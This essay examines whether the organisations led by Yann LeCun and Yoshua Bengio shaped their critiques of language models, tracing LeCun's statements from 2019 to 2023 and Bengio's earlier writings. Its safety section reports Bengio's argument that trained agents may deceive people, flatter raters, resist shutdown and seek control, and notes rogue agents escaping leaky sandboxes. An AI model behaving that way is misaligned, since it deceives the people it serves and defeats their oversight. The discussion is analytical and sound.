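# Institutional incentives and the critiques of language models by Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio

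## The two critics, their organisations and the charge of motivated reasoning

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research helped to make neural networks the main method of artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery named them and Geoffrey Hinton winners of the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing (ACM, 2019). Both have since become critics of the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or carry out tasks. LeCun holds that LLMs lack something that human-level intelligence needs, and that scaling (using more data, computing power and parameters with the same basic method) will not supply it. Bengio holds that the way companies train their leading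 models gives those models goals or behaviour that people may be unable to control.

Each man also leads an organisation that stands to gain if he is right. LeCun is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company building an alternative to LLMs. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit building an alternative to AI agents. Some may suspect that the organisations shaped the critiques. The obvious reply is that the critiques came first and led to the organisations.

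### Two careers

The simplest evidence on the charge of motivated reasoning is what each man said before and after he took up a post, so the dates matter. LeCun's dates come mainly from Smith's (2025) profile, *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, and from Fortune (2025), which reported his role at AMI Labs. Bengio's come from LawZero (2025), Hemmadi's (2025) *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*, and Yoshua Bengio's website.

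| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Professor, New York University (NYU) | 2003 to the present |
| LeCun | Founding director of FAIR, Facebook's research lab | From December 2013 |
| LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Facebook (later Meta) | In post by March 2019; left Meta in late 2025 |
| LeCun | Executive chairman, AMI Labs | From the company's launch in late 2025 |
| Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | In post by March 2019; still there in 2026 |
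| Bengio | Founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute | Scientific director in March 2019; now scientific adviser |
| Bengio | President and scientific director, LawZero | From 3 June 2025; co-president from 19 June 2025 |

Both men have kept their university chairs, which they would hold however the argument about LLMs turned out. LeCun moved from a company that builds LLMs to one that bets against them, so he has had opposite stakes in the argument at different times. Bengio's career doesn't allow as clear a comparison of his views under different incentives, because he moved from a research institute to a nonprofit that began inside it.

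### The capability critique

An LLM generates text by next-token prediction, which means it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. LeCun grants that this works surprisingly well for language.

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun makes three objections to LLMs. The first is that nobody can predict the physical world in full detail. A model can assign probabilities to a finite list of words, but no one knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. The second is that a pure LLM has no world model, meaning a learned model that takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time t + 1. Without one, it cannot plan by searching for actions that lead to a desired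 result. The third is that developers fill gaps by training on experts' answers, but the possible questions are endless, so a model that looks brilliant can fail on something basic when the question is unusual. He concludes that scaling the present method is not enough, and that building machines that understand and plan as well as animals and people will take a few conceptual breakthroughs.

LeCun's own design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It turns each observation into an embedding, a short list of numbers that leaves out unpredictable detail, and predicts the next embedding instead of the next frame. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, gives a compact version. An encoder maps the observation oₜ to an embedding zₜ, and a predictor uses zₜ and the action aₜ to estimate the next embedding, ẑₜ₊₁. Training reduces the squared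 distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². On its own, that objective allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every frame to the same point and every prediction is correct. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second term that pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution.

To choose actions, the system encodes a picture of the goal and runs many candidate sequences of actions through the predictor. It keeps the sequences whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, generates similar ones, and repeats the process. It then carries out the first few actions and plans again from the new camera image. The model has only 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. Its success at small tasks, such as pushing a block to a target position, is good evidence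 that the mechanism works but very little evidence that it leads to human-level intelligence.

The scope of LeCun's critique depends largely on what he means by a "pure" LLM. He accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a primitive form of search and says that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs". He also accepts that software can check a program or a proof, so that a system can learn from its own attempts. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, according to *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. His examples of failure came from the physical world, where no company has built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. His central claim, that predicting text is no route to understanding the physical world,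 is fairly firm, but the range of systems he counts as LLMs could change. A critic with a stake in the thesis might redefine the term to protect it, but an honest critic might also redefine it after looking at new results.

### The safety critique

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio starts from how developers train models and describes training in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate what people write. Because people write in pursuit of goals, the patterns it learns reflect those goals. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the network by trial and error so that behaviour they reward becomes more likely. They reward correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, completed tasks in the outside world ("agentic training"), and replies that human raters approve of. Raters can be mistaken or swayed by flattery, so a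 model can learn to please them without learning to be honest.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the critique in full. An agent observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Nobody can write down exactly what people find unacceptable, so the goal that developers specify may permit things they never wanted (goal misspecification). Even if the goal is specified perfectly, the network may learn a different one, and the difference may appear only after release (goal misgeneralisation). Staying switched on and gaining control over its surroundings help an agent achieve any goal, so a capable agent may do both, and may deceive people if that helps too. The danger grows with the agent's capability. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood of catastrophe very hard to determine, and they base much of the case for caution on how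 severe it would be.

As an alternative, Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. One part generates theories that would explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable a statement is. A developer could use the system to check an agent's actions. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had chosen. Bengio and colleagues argue that extra computing power makes an agent riskier but makes Scientist AI safer, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities. They admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to reach a goal and reporting the result of each step.

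### Which interest bears on which claim

The two critiques are logically separate. LLMs could stall well short of human-level intelligence and still do serious harm as agents with internet access, or scaling could reach human-level intelligence and the resulting systems could turn out to be controllable. The critics do disagree about scaling, since Bengio and colleagues hold that larger networks, more data and more computation have brought steady gains for a decade, and much of their alarm depends on those gains continuing.

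LeCun and Bengio also want world models for different purposes. Scientist AI would use one to explain observations, while LeCun wants machines to use one to plan how to reach a goal. A system that observes, plans and acts towards a goal is an agent in Bengio's sense, so the safety critique, if it is right, may well apply to what AMI Labs intends to build. This gives the company a reason to hope that the critique is wrong.

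LeCun does think it is wrong, but his capability critique does not entail this. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports the view quoted in its title. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the same interview, LeCun attributed recent incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run models under test.

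At Meta, LeCun's doubts about LLMs ran against his employer's products. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) credits him with overseeing the development of Llama, Meta's family of LLMs. At AMI Labs, the business plan is based on those doubts. The company's *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes generative methods as "astonishingly successful" for language but says they work badly on data from cameras and other sensors. Reassurance about AI risk suits both employers. If his doubts about LLMs had hardened when he left Meta, the change would be worth explaining, but a steady view of AI risk across the same move would be almost no evidence of whether a stake influenced him.

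LawZero's interest is almost entirely in the safety critique, because its funders are paying for a safe alternative to agents. It has no obvious interest in LLMs failing to scale, since a stall would, if anything, make its work less urgent.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one has an interest in, often without knowing it. Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes what he says, because he has been stricter with the arguments against it than with the arguments for it. He can convince himself only when he finds reasons that seem good to him, so the effect should be largest where the evidence is thin or mixed, as it is for some forecasts in both critiques.

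Lying and motivated reasoning require different evidence. A private email in which a man doubts what he tells the public would be strong evidence that he is lying. But a motivated reasoner can believe what he says, so neither the absence of such an email nor his obvious sincerity would clear him.

In an open letter of October 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) wrote that for a long time he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" about the dangers of AI. He told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that others would find the fixes in time. He attributes this to love of his work and does not mention a salary. He also points out that LawZero answers to no shareholders. That removes one kind of pressure, though a nonprofit still needs grants, staff and a reputation.

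LeCun has a similar attachment. He told Manyika that he had worked on prediction from video for at least ten years before prediction from text took off, so his commitment to the rival approach long predates AMI Labs. Someone who asks only whether a view is older than an organisation will miss interests like these.

### Shaping, selection and amplification

Three explanations could connect a critic's view to his organisation. They lead one to expect different things.

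| Explanation | Dates | Wording | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaping**: the organisation's interests produced or changed the view | The view appears or reverses after the stake begins | The arguments follow the organisation's products and change when the products do | He drops or softens the view after leaving, and rarely pays a price for it |
| **Selection**: the view came first, and the critic founded, joined or left organisations to suit it | The view predates the stake | The core argument stays the same from one employer to the next | He holds the view when it costs him, and moves to where he can act on it |
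| **Amplification**: the view came first, but its emphasis, confidence or publicity grew with the stake | The view predates the stake; the change of tone comes after | Same core, fewer qualifications, bolder forecasts | More public appearances and sharper attacks on rivals, with little change in the research |

Dates can distinguish shaping from selection and amplification, but not the last two from each other. That requires comparing wording, which is tricky because a critic may justifiably grow more confident as the evidence improves. The fairest yardstick would be whether confidence rose as much among experts who saw the same evidence and had no such stake.

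More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Selection might explain why a man founds a company, and amplification might explain what he says on stage a year later. The explanation for LeCun's view of LLMs may also differ from the one for his view of AI risk. When LawZero launched, Bengio called it the result of a scientific direction he had taken in 2023, which is an account of selection. He has an interest in that account, but because it includes a date, readers can check it against his writings from before June 2025.

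### Weighing an observation

The likelihood ratio puts these different kinds of evidence on one scale. It answers a single question: how much more probable is this observation under one explanation than under another? To update, multiply the starting odds by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | selection) ÷ P(observation | shaping)

If a critic voiced his scepticism before the stake existed, that observation might have, purely for illustration, a probability of 0.2 under shaping and 0.8 under selection. The probability under shaping is not zero because he might have expressed a passing doubt that an organisation later turned into a doctrine. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so even odds become 4 to 1 for selection. A reader who began at 4 to 1 for shaping would end at even odds.

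Amplification also assumes that the view came first, so this comparison gives the early statement a probability of 0.8 under that explanation too. The ratio between selection and amplification is therefore 1, and the statement does not help distinguish them. If the three explanations start at one third each, shaping falls to about 11% and the others rise to about 44% each.

If one interview expressing a doubt has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, five interviews from the same year repeating that doubt do not multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, because someone who has said something once will probably say it again whatever his reasons. Some of the most quotable statements are nearly worthless as evidence. A founder would praise his own company's approach at its launch under all three explanations, so the ratio is close to 1. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are rarer and usually carry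 more weight.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Even a proven motive does not make a technical claim false, and rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. LeCun's argument that nobody can compute a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames can be judged on the mathematics, whatever AMI Labs is worth. Researchers with no tie to LawZero can test whether agents deceive the people who train them. Motive matters more when outsiders have to rely on an expert's judgement, such as a forecast of how long human-level AI will take or a claim that the risk of extinction is negligible. An expert's interest is then a reason to give that judgement less weight and to look for someone without the same interest, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

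## LeCun's statements on language models from 2019 to early 2023

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the early 1990s, makes the most specific accusation against LeCun. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, written in November 2025 as news of LeCun's planned company was spreading, Marcus (2025) claimed that it was "only when ChatGPT eclipsed Meta" that LeCun became sharply critical of LLMs in public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If Marcus is right, LeCun became a sharp public critic of the technology just after Meta, his employer, had lost the race to popularise it, which would mean that institutional incentives shaped his criticism.

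Marcus has two main pieces of evidence. In 2019, LeCun accused him of a "rearguard action" when Marcus argued on Twitter that OpenAI's GPT-2 had no proper model of the world. In November 2022, LeCun was still promoting Galactica, Meta's LLM for scientists, as "amazing work". Marcus says LeCun "fully changed his mind" a few weeks later, after Galactica had failed and ChatGPT had become popular.

Marcus qualified his claim with "sharply" and "fully", so a few mild doubts before November 2022 wouldn't contradict him. But the suspicion is persuasive only if the earlier doubts really were mild.

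### Observation and text, 2015 to 2019

Part of LeCun's present view predates GPT-2. In a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, he, Bengio and Hinton held that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, not by being told the name of every object. They expected machine learning of this kind to become far more important. They did not criticize learning from text, and they expected deep learning to have a large impact on language understanding soon. Marcus fairly objects that the review mentions common sense only once, in passing. The review therefore supports LeCun's later claim that machines should learn by observation, but not his claim that text won't be enough.

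In 2026, LeCun told Manyika that he had long advocated self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its own input, but had not expected it to succeed mainly in language. People usually remember their own foresight as better than it was, so his admission of a wrong forecast makes the account a bit more believable. The account also suggests that LeCun was irritated with LLMs partly because his favourite method had succeeded in what he thought was the wrong medium, a reason unrelated to Meta's position in the market.

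LeCun made the "rearguard" remark during a feud with Marcus. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls that they were once friends and held a civil debate at NYU in 2017. In January 2018 he published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which LeCun dismissed as "mostly wrong". Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, and LeCun could reject that remedy while also doubting GPT-2. Still, if LeCun already thought that GPT-2 lacked a model of the world, he could have conceded that point instead of mocking Marcus. So the remark is some evidence that he hadn't yet reached his later view, or at least that he wasn't ready to express it to Marcus.

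LeCun's defense of GPT-2 in 2019 is poor evidence that Facebook's interests were behind his position. GPT-2 belonged to OpenAI, and Facebook gained nothing when its chief AI scientist defended it. LeCun had just won the Turing Award for his work in deep learning, and he had the field's reputation to protect.

### The Facebook post of October 2020

OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in the summer of 2020. On 27 October LeCun wrote on Facebook that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of such models (Robitzki, *The "Godfather of AI" Just Trashed GPT-3*). He compared building intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building "high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". Such an aircraft might break altitude records, he wrote, but reaching the moon would take "a completely different approach" (The Next Web, *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3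 is 'not very good'*, 2020). His reason, given in a longer extract in Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*, was that whatever GPT-3 seems to know about the world comes from "the statistics of text" and is "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality".

LeCun wrote this post in 2020, 25 months before ChatGPT's release, which is enough to refute the version of the charge in which ChatGPT's success produced his view. Boing Boing's *Facebook AI scientist has a good take on GPT-3* (2020) covered the post the day it appeared, and Analytics Drift reported that it went viral.

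LeCun's October 2020 post casts doubt on two of Marcus's claims about who came first. Marcus writes that he was probably the first person to doubt scaling in public, "back in 2022", but LeCun had done so in 2020. Marcus also says that the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender and colleagues (2021), a well-known critique of LLMs, preceded LeCun's loud criticism, but the post is older than that paper. Marcus could have made a stronger claim, because in February 2020, eight months before LeCun's post, he wrote that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle".

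LeCun's argument in the post goes well beyond his evidence. He cited a test of GPT-3 by Nabla, a health technology company. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire describe trying the model on six kinds of medical task, from booking appointments to diagnosis. GPT-3 offered a 7pm slot to a patient who had asked for 6pm. It found the $10 charge for an X-ray in a four-page table of insurance benefits but could not add up the charges for several examinations. It also missed a pulmonary embolism and told a mock patient that suicide was a good idea.

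Nabla's testers chose individual conversations to show, without a score or a comparison group. Riera and colleagues noted that rewording a question could produce a very different answer. They concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready for health care, but they also expected language models to improve "at a fast pace". LeCun used their results to support a claim about the whole method. GPT-3's failure to add two small sums is evidence about GPT-3, but not strong evidence about what a larger or differently trained model could do. To support his general claim, LeCun needed an argument about what text leaves out, and he only sketches one in the post. He probably held the general view already and saw Nabla's test as a good occasion to express it.

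Facebook had a modest stake in what LeCun wrote about GPT-3 in October 2020. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, and LeCun also wrote that other approaches did better than GPT-3 at answering questions and holding conversations, which Facebook's own researchers worked on. But no chatbot had yet embarrassed Facebook, so the rivalry was much less intense than it would be two years later.

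### The tie to Nabla

LeCun had a closer interest in Nabla, the company whose test he cited. The Next Web reported that two of his former colleagues at Facebook had co-founded it, and Riera and colleagues thanked him for reading drafts. Neither mentioned a financial tie. Five years later, in a press release of 18 December 2025, Nabla (2025) called him "a founding investor and long-time advisor". Alexandre LeBrun, a co-founder of Nabla and its chief executive at the time, said that LeCun had invested in the company and championed its approach "from day one". firstminute capital, one of Nabla's backers, gives 2018 as the company's founding year. If Nabla's account is accurate, LeCun was already an investor when he publicly cited its test.

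Older descriptions of LeCun's relationship with Nabla are vaguer. A company profile published by Numeum, a French trade association, lists LeCun and the product designer Tony Fadell as advisers. The December 2025 release has nearly the same sentence, but with "investors" instead of "advisors". firstminute capital also lists LeCun as an adviser, together with Megan Mahoney, the doctor whom Riera and colleagues thanked alongside him. Femtech Insider's report on a €17 million funding round named six backers, none of them LeCun. These sources are consistent with a small personal investment in 2018, but that date comes from a release announcing a partnership between Nabla and LeCun's new company, and both had a reason to emphasize a long relationship.

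The Next Web, Robitzki, Analytics Drift and Boing Boing do not mention LeCun disclosing a stake in Nabla in 2020. They reproduce only extracts from the post, so he may have disclosed it in a passage that none of them quoted. LeCun had commented on the draft, knew the founders and, by Nabla's later account, was an investor, but most people who read the coverage would have taken Nabla's test for an outsider's check on GPT-3 whether or not he disclosed the stake.

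It is less clear whether LeCun's stake in Nabla would have inclined him for or against language models. The app that Femtech Insider described offered women chat-based support from human health professionals, and a company selling that service could benefit from the claim that a chatbot can't replace a doctor. Nabla also got a lot of free publicity from a viral post. But Riera and colleagues wrote that Nabla was working on uses of language models, and the company later sold an assistant that writes clinical notes. LeBrun said in the 2025 release that world models would "complement today's LLMs". An investor in such a business should want LLMs to get better. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that Bengio took part in a 2022 funding round for Abridge, a competitor of Nabla's, so investing in this kind of business doesn't imply a particular view of LLMs. LeCun's stake might explain why he chose this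 test, but it poorly explains why he thought that scaling language models would fail.

The tie later grew. The December 2025 agreement gives Nabla first access to AMI Labs' world models, and LeBrun left his post as Nabla's chief executive to run AMI Labs. He remains at Nabla, whose 2026 leadership page, *Bringing clinicians back to patients*, lists him as executive chairman and chief AI scientist. Although the 2020 post is five years older than AMI Labs, LeCun probably had a financial tie to the man who now runs the company when he wrote it. Defenders who cite the post as the view of a scientist with no commercial interest are therefore claiming too much.

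### The position paper and the *Noema* essay of 2022

LeCun proposed an alternative in early March 2022, according to The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*. It was an architecture of several modules with a world model at the centre. In June he published a longer version as a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Wollowski (2024), in lecture slides on the paper, quotes its aim of building machines that learn "more like animals and humans" and that can reason and plan. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Do current AI models have a congenital learning disability?*, summarises the paper's message on the main debate of the time as scale and reward aren't everything. "Reward" refers to the belief that reinforcement learning would eventually produce general intelligence.

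LeCun did not claim to have a working system. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview about the paper, he said "We need to build rockets", but he could give only the basic principles, not the details. He also said that existing deep learning might be one component of an intelligent system but lacked "essential pieces".

The paper did not attack a competitor's product, and Meta had no obvious commercial reason to want it. But LeCun had his own reason. He was proposing a research programme that would need people and computing power, and he stood to benefit if others believed that the popular approach was a dead end. He has much the same interest at AMI Labs, where he needs support from investors instead of an employer.

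LeCun made his fullest argument against LLMs in August 2022, in an essay for the magazine *Noema* with the philosopher Jacob Browning. *AI and the limits of language* argues that language is only one way to represent knowledge. It works well for distinct objects, their properties and the relations between them, but badly for irregular shapes, the motion of objects or the movements a surfer needs to ride a wave. The essay also argues that sentences carry little information by themselves. People understand "the box was in the pen" because they know, mostly from experience, how big boxes, ink pens and playpens are.

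An LLM makes up for some of this by picking up context from the surrounding text. Browning and LeCun grant that this context gives it "some genuine understanding", enough to explain a joke or solve a word problem. But they call the understanding shallow, like that of a student who has mastered the jargon, and point out that a model could explain long division without being able to do it. They conclude that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", even if training continued until the heat death of the universe.

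The argument is weakest where it moves from "language leaves a lot out" to "never". That step assumes that a model cannot recover what individual sentences leave out by comparing billions of them. The essay gives reasons to think such recovery is unlikely but does not show that it is impossible. Some of the supporting examples, such as a memory of about one paragraph, described only the models of the time. The claim is also limited to systems trained "on language alone", so it does not cover a system that also learns from images or from acting in the world.

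The essay is a bigger problem for Marcus's timeline than the 2020 post because its criticism is so sharp. It concludes that language models would never be much like us, even if trained until the heat death of the universe. Browning and LeCun took their main examples from Google and OpenAI, but their conclusion applies just as much to BlenderBot 3, an LLM chatbot that LeCun's employer, Meta, released that same summer.

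In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, published the day after the ZDNET interview and before ChatGPT, Marcus (2022) quoted the essay's heat-death line and called the case "strong". He complained that LeCun gave him no credit, but wrote that LeCun "probably reached these conclusions honestly", after seeing the failures of existing systems. The same article accuses LeCun of a "completely dishonest" remark about Marcus, so Marcus wasn't being polite. By 2025 he was writing of a "plagiarism of ideas" and dating LeCun's change of mind to the weeks after Galactica. The 2022 version deserves more weight because Marcus wrote it close to the events and, although already angry with LeCun, gave an explanation that favoured him.

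### Galactica

Meta launched Galactica on 15 November 2022, three months after the essay. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023). Meta advertised that it could summarise literature, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles, and LeCun tweeted that from a short prompt it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Users soon found that it invented papers, sometimes under real scientists' names, and that it wrote as fluently about the history of bears in space as about proteins. Meta took the demonstration offline on 17 November. LeCun tweeted that it was no longer possible to have fun "by casually misusing it", and added, "Happy?"

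The statistician Andrew Gelman objected that Meta had decided to withdraw the Galactica demonstration and LeCun was blaming the critics for it. LeCun replied in the comments under Gelman's post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022). He described Galactica as "a super predictive keyboard" and as a research project, not a product. He said the team that built it was so upset by the reaction that it withdrew the demonstration without any order from management. He added that he had felt compelled to defend his colleagues against critics who had accused them of ill intent. A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had withdrawn the demonstration to avoid misleading people and had probably misjudged expectations.

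The description of a predictive keyboard fits LeCun's earlier view quite well. In 2020 he had called GPT-3 "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help", and someone can like a writing aid without believing that it leads to human-level intelligence. His launch tweet is harder to reconcile with his earlier statements, because in it he claimed that the system would generate a paper with relevant references, which a keyboard does not do. He had said in August that LLMs have only a shallow understanding, so he had good reason to expect bad references in November.

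LeCun treated the published failures of OpenAI's GPT-3 as informative, but those of Meta's Galactica as abuse of the model. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 had classed health care as a high-stakes area and diagnosis as an unsupported use. Nabla tested the model in health care anyway, and LeCun publicised the failures. Galactica's developers had also warned users that it was prone to hallucination (stating false things fluently). When outsiders asked it about the benefits of eating crushed glass and posted the results, LeCun compared their complaints to a demand to ban kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. In both cases, testers pushed a model beyond its recommended use and published the worst answers.

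That is close to motivated reasoning, though LeCun has a partial defence. He had used Nabla's test to argue that GPT-3 was overrated, not that OpenAI should withdraw it, whereas some of Galactica's critics claimed that it would destroy society. He also said that some of the criticism was informative. These points explain his anger at the more extreme reactions, but not the launch tweet. Loyalty to a distressed team would explain his behaviour as well as loyalty to Meta would, and nothing in the episode distinguishes the two.

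### ChatGPT and LLaMA

In an online talk in January 2023, LeCun said ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques. According to ZDNET's report of the talk, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, he called it good engineering and compared it to IBM's Watson, the computer that competed on *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He also said that OpenAI was "not particularly advanced compared to the other labs", a line that his own university, NYU Tandon, reproduced on its website. Popular Science reported that he said Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models.

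LeCun's comments on ChatGPT came at a bad time for Meta. News had just broken that Microsoft would reportedly put another $10 billion into OpenAI, while Meta's own recent models were BlenderBot 3 and Galactica. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, wrote that the ZDNET headline read like a classic case of sour grapes, but also reported that AI researchers generally agreed with LeCun's basic point. LeCun tweeted that he was not criticising OpenAI and only wanted to correct a public perception that it was far ahead of everyone else.

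These remarks are about who invented what and who is ahead, which is separate from LeCun's critique of what language models can do. ChatGPT could be built entirely from familiar parts and still be an early step towards human-level intelligence. Marcus's suspicion fits the remarks about novelty best, because Meta gained directly if people believed that OpenAI had no special lead. Those remarks were also largely accurate, since other companies did have the technology. On 24 February Meta released LLaMA, which VentureBeat says took the research world by storm.

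In the same weeks, LeCun repeated roughly what he had said about GPT-3 in 2020. On 22 January he tweeted that LLMs still make things up but are fine as writing aids, according to Digital Trends' *The AI expert at Meta has some harsh criticism of ChatGPT*. When LLaMA came out and someone asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get it, he blamed the reception of Galactica, saying that people "threw vitriol at our face".

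### What remains of the accusation

Marcus's date is wrong, but a better version of his charge is available: LeCun was hard on other companies' models and easy on Meta's.

| Date | Model at issue | Owner | LeCun's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Dismisses Marcus's criticism of it |
| October 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Shallow, and scaling it up won't produce intelligent machines |
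| August 2022 | Any model trained on language alone | Google, OpenAI, Meta and others | Will never approximate human intelligence |
| November 2022 | Galactica | Meta | Amazing work; critics misused it |
| January 2023 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Well engineered, not innovative |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Promotes it as open research |

The pattern holds in the last three rows but not in the first and third. In 2019 LeCun defended a competitor's model against a critic, and in August 2022 he condemned a whole class of models that included his employer's. Ownership predicts his tone about individual products fairly well, especially after November 2022. It does not predict his claim about where LLMs lead, which he made in 2020 and again in 2022. So Marcus is right that LeCun was inconsistent, but mostly in how he talked about products.

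Marcus is probably also right that LeCun became more vocal after ChatGPT. Marcus noticed a change at the time, joking in early 2023 that LeCun had begun "to channel Marcus". Meta's incentives may have amplified LeCun's criticism, but press demand could also explain the change. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and journalists suddenly wanted prominent researchers' opinions of it. If researchers with no stake in Meta became more vocal at the same rate, Meta's incentives aren't needed to explain why LeCun did.

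The complaint about credit is also justified. The *Noema* essay names neither Marcus nor Bender. Marcus had written in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon, and LeCun used the same image in his ZDNET interview ten years later. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar complaint about world models, which he had been proposing since 1990. But failing to credit predecessors is a different fault from bending one's views to suit an employer. If anything, the first accusation weakens the second, because the more of his critique LeCun took from Marcus, who had no stake in Meta's success, the less of it can have come from Meta.

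Marcus also has an interest in this history. His article is largely about who said things first, and the later LeCun changed his mind, the clearer it is that Marcus came first. Readers therefore have a reason to check his dates, several of which are wrong, though his interest doesn't make his quotations less accurate. He also cites a survey by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, to show that LeCun is no lone genius. Most respondents shared LeCun's doubts about LLMs, and when a view is that common, Meta's rivalry with OpenAI is hardly needed to explain why he holds it.

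The dates of these texts cannot separate LeCun's opinions from his employment at Facebook, because the company was already paying him when he wrote all of them, including the *Nature* review. He could not have judged LLMs before he joined the company, because there were none to judge. A sceptic can therefore leave ChatGPT out of the explanation and argue that Facebook was already behind OpenAI in 2020. If that explained his criticism, LeCun should have softened it once Meta had a successful LLM of its own. Instead, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told TIME, for its profile *Yann LeCun*, that the craze for LLMs was a misdirected fad that would soon hit a dead end.

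## Bengio's writings from the limits of deep learning to Scientist AI

It is easier to tell whether Bengio's views came before his organisation than whether LeCun's did. Bengio launched LawZero after years of papers and interviews on two separate questions, what neural networks lack and whether they are dangerous. He had strong opinions on the first by 2016 but did not make the second the centre of his research until 2023.

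Bengio's safety work reuses a lot of his earlier work. Even if LawZero didn't exist, a reader could therefore suspect that he had a favourite research programme and, once the public began to worry about AI, found a new reason for people to support it.

### What he thought deep learning lacked

In January, Knight (2016) interviewed Bengio about the state of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* Bengio pointed out that people had to label huge numbers of images to teach a car what a pedestrian looks like, while humans and animals learn without such labels. "We're missing something big," he said. He also wanted to combine deep learning with reasoning and logic.

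The following year, Bengio (2017) proposed a mechanism in *The Consciousness Prior*, starting from the observation that a conscious thought involves only a few concepts, although the brain holds far more information. In his design, an encoder turns each observation sₜ into a large internal state, hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁). A second network selects a few elements of that state to form a "conscious state", cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ), where the random noise zₜ varies the selection. A verifier, V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ), compares an earlier thought with the present state and can estimate the probability that the thought was true.

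In 2017, Bengio argued that a machine should predict a few abstract variables. People can predict whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table, he noted, but not every pixel of the scene afterwards. The same idea is behind LeCun's JEPA, and Bengio published it long before AMI Labs or LawZero existed. He had no results to report at the time and recommended starting with toy experiments.

In December 2019 Bengio spoke at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on moving from "System 1" to "System 2" deep learning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised these terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) illustrate them with a driver who chats to a passenger on a familiar route home but has to stop talking and think when roadworks block the way. They thought neural networks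 were good at the first kind of thinking and bad at the second.

Goyal and Bengio begin with an assumption behind most machine learning, that a system will meet the same kind of examples in use as in training. If that assumption fails, the designer can't predict how well the system will perform without assuming something else about how the new situation relates to the old one. They suggest an assumption about causal structure. The equation E = mc² holds whatever else changes, whereas a rule that a country's output grows by 5% a year holds only until circumstances change. A learner that stores knowledge as separate causal mechanisms can keep most of them in a new situation and revise the few that no longer apply.

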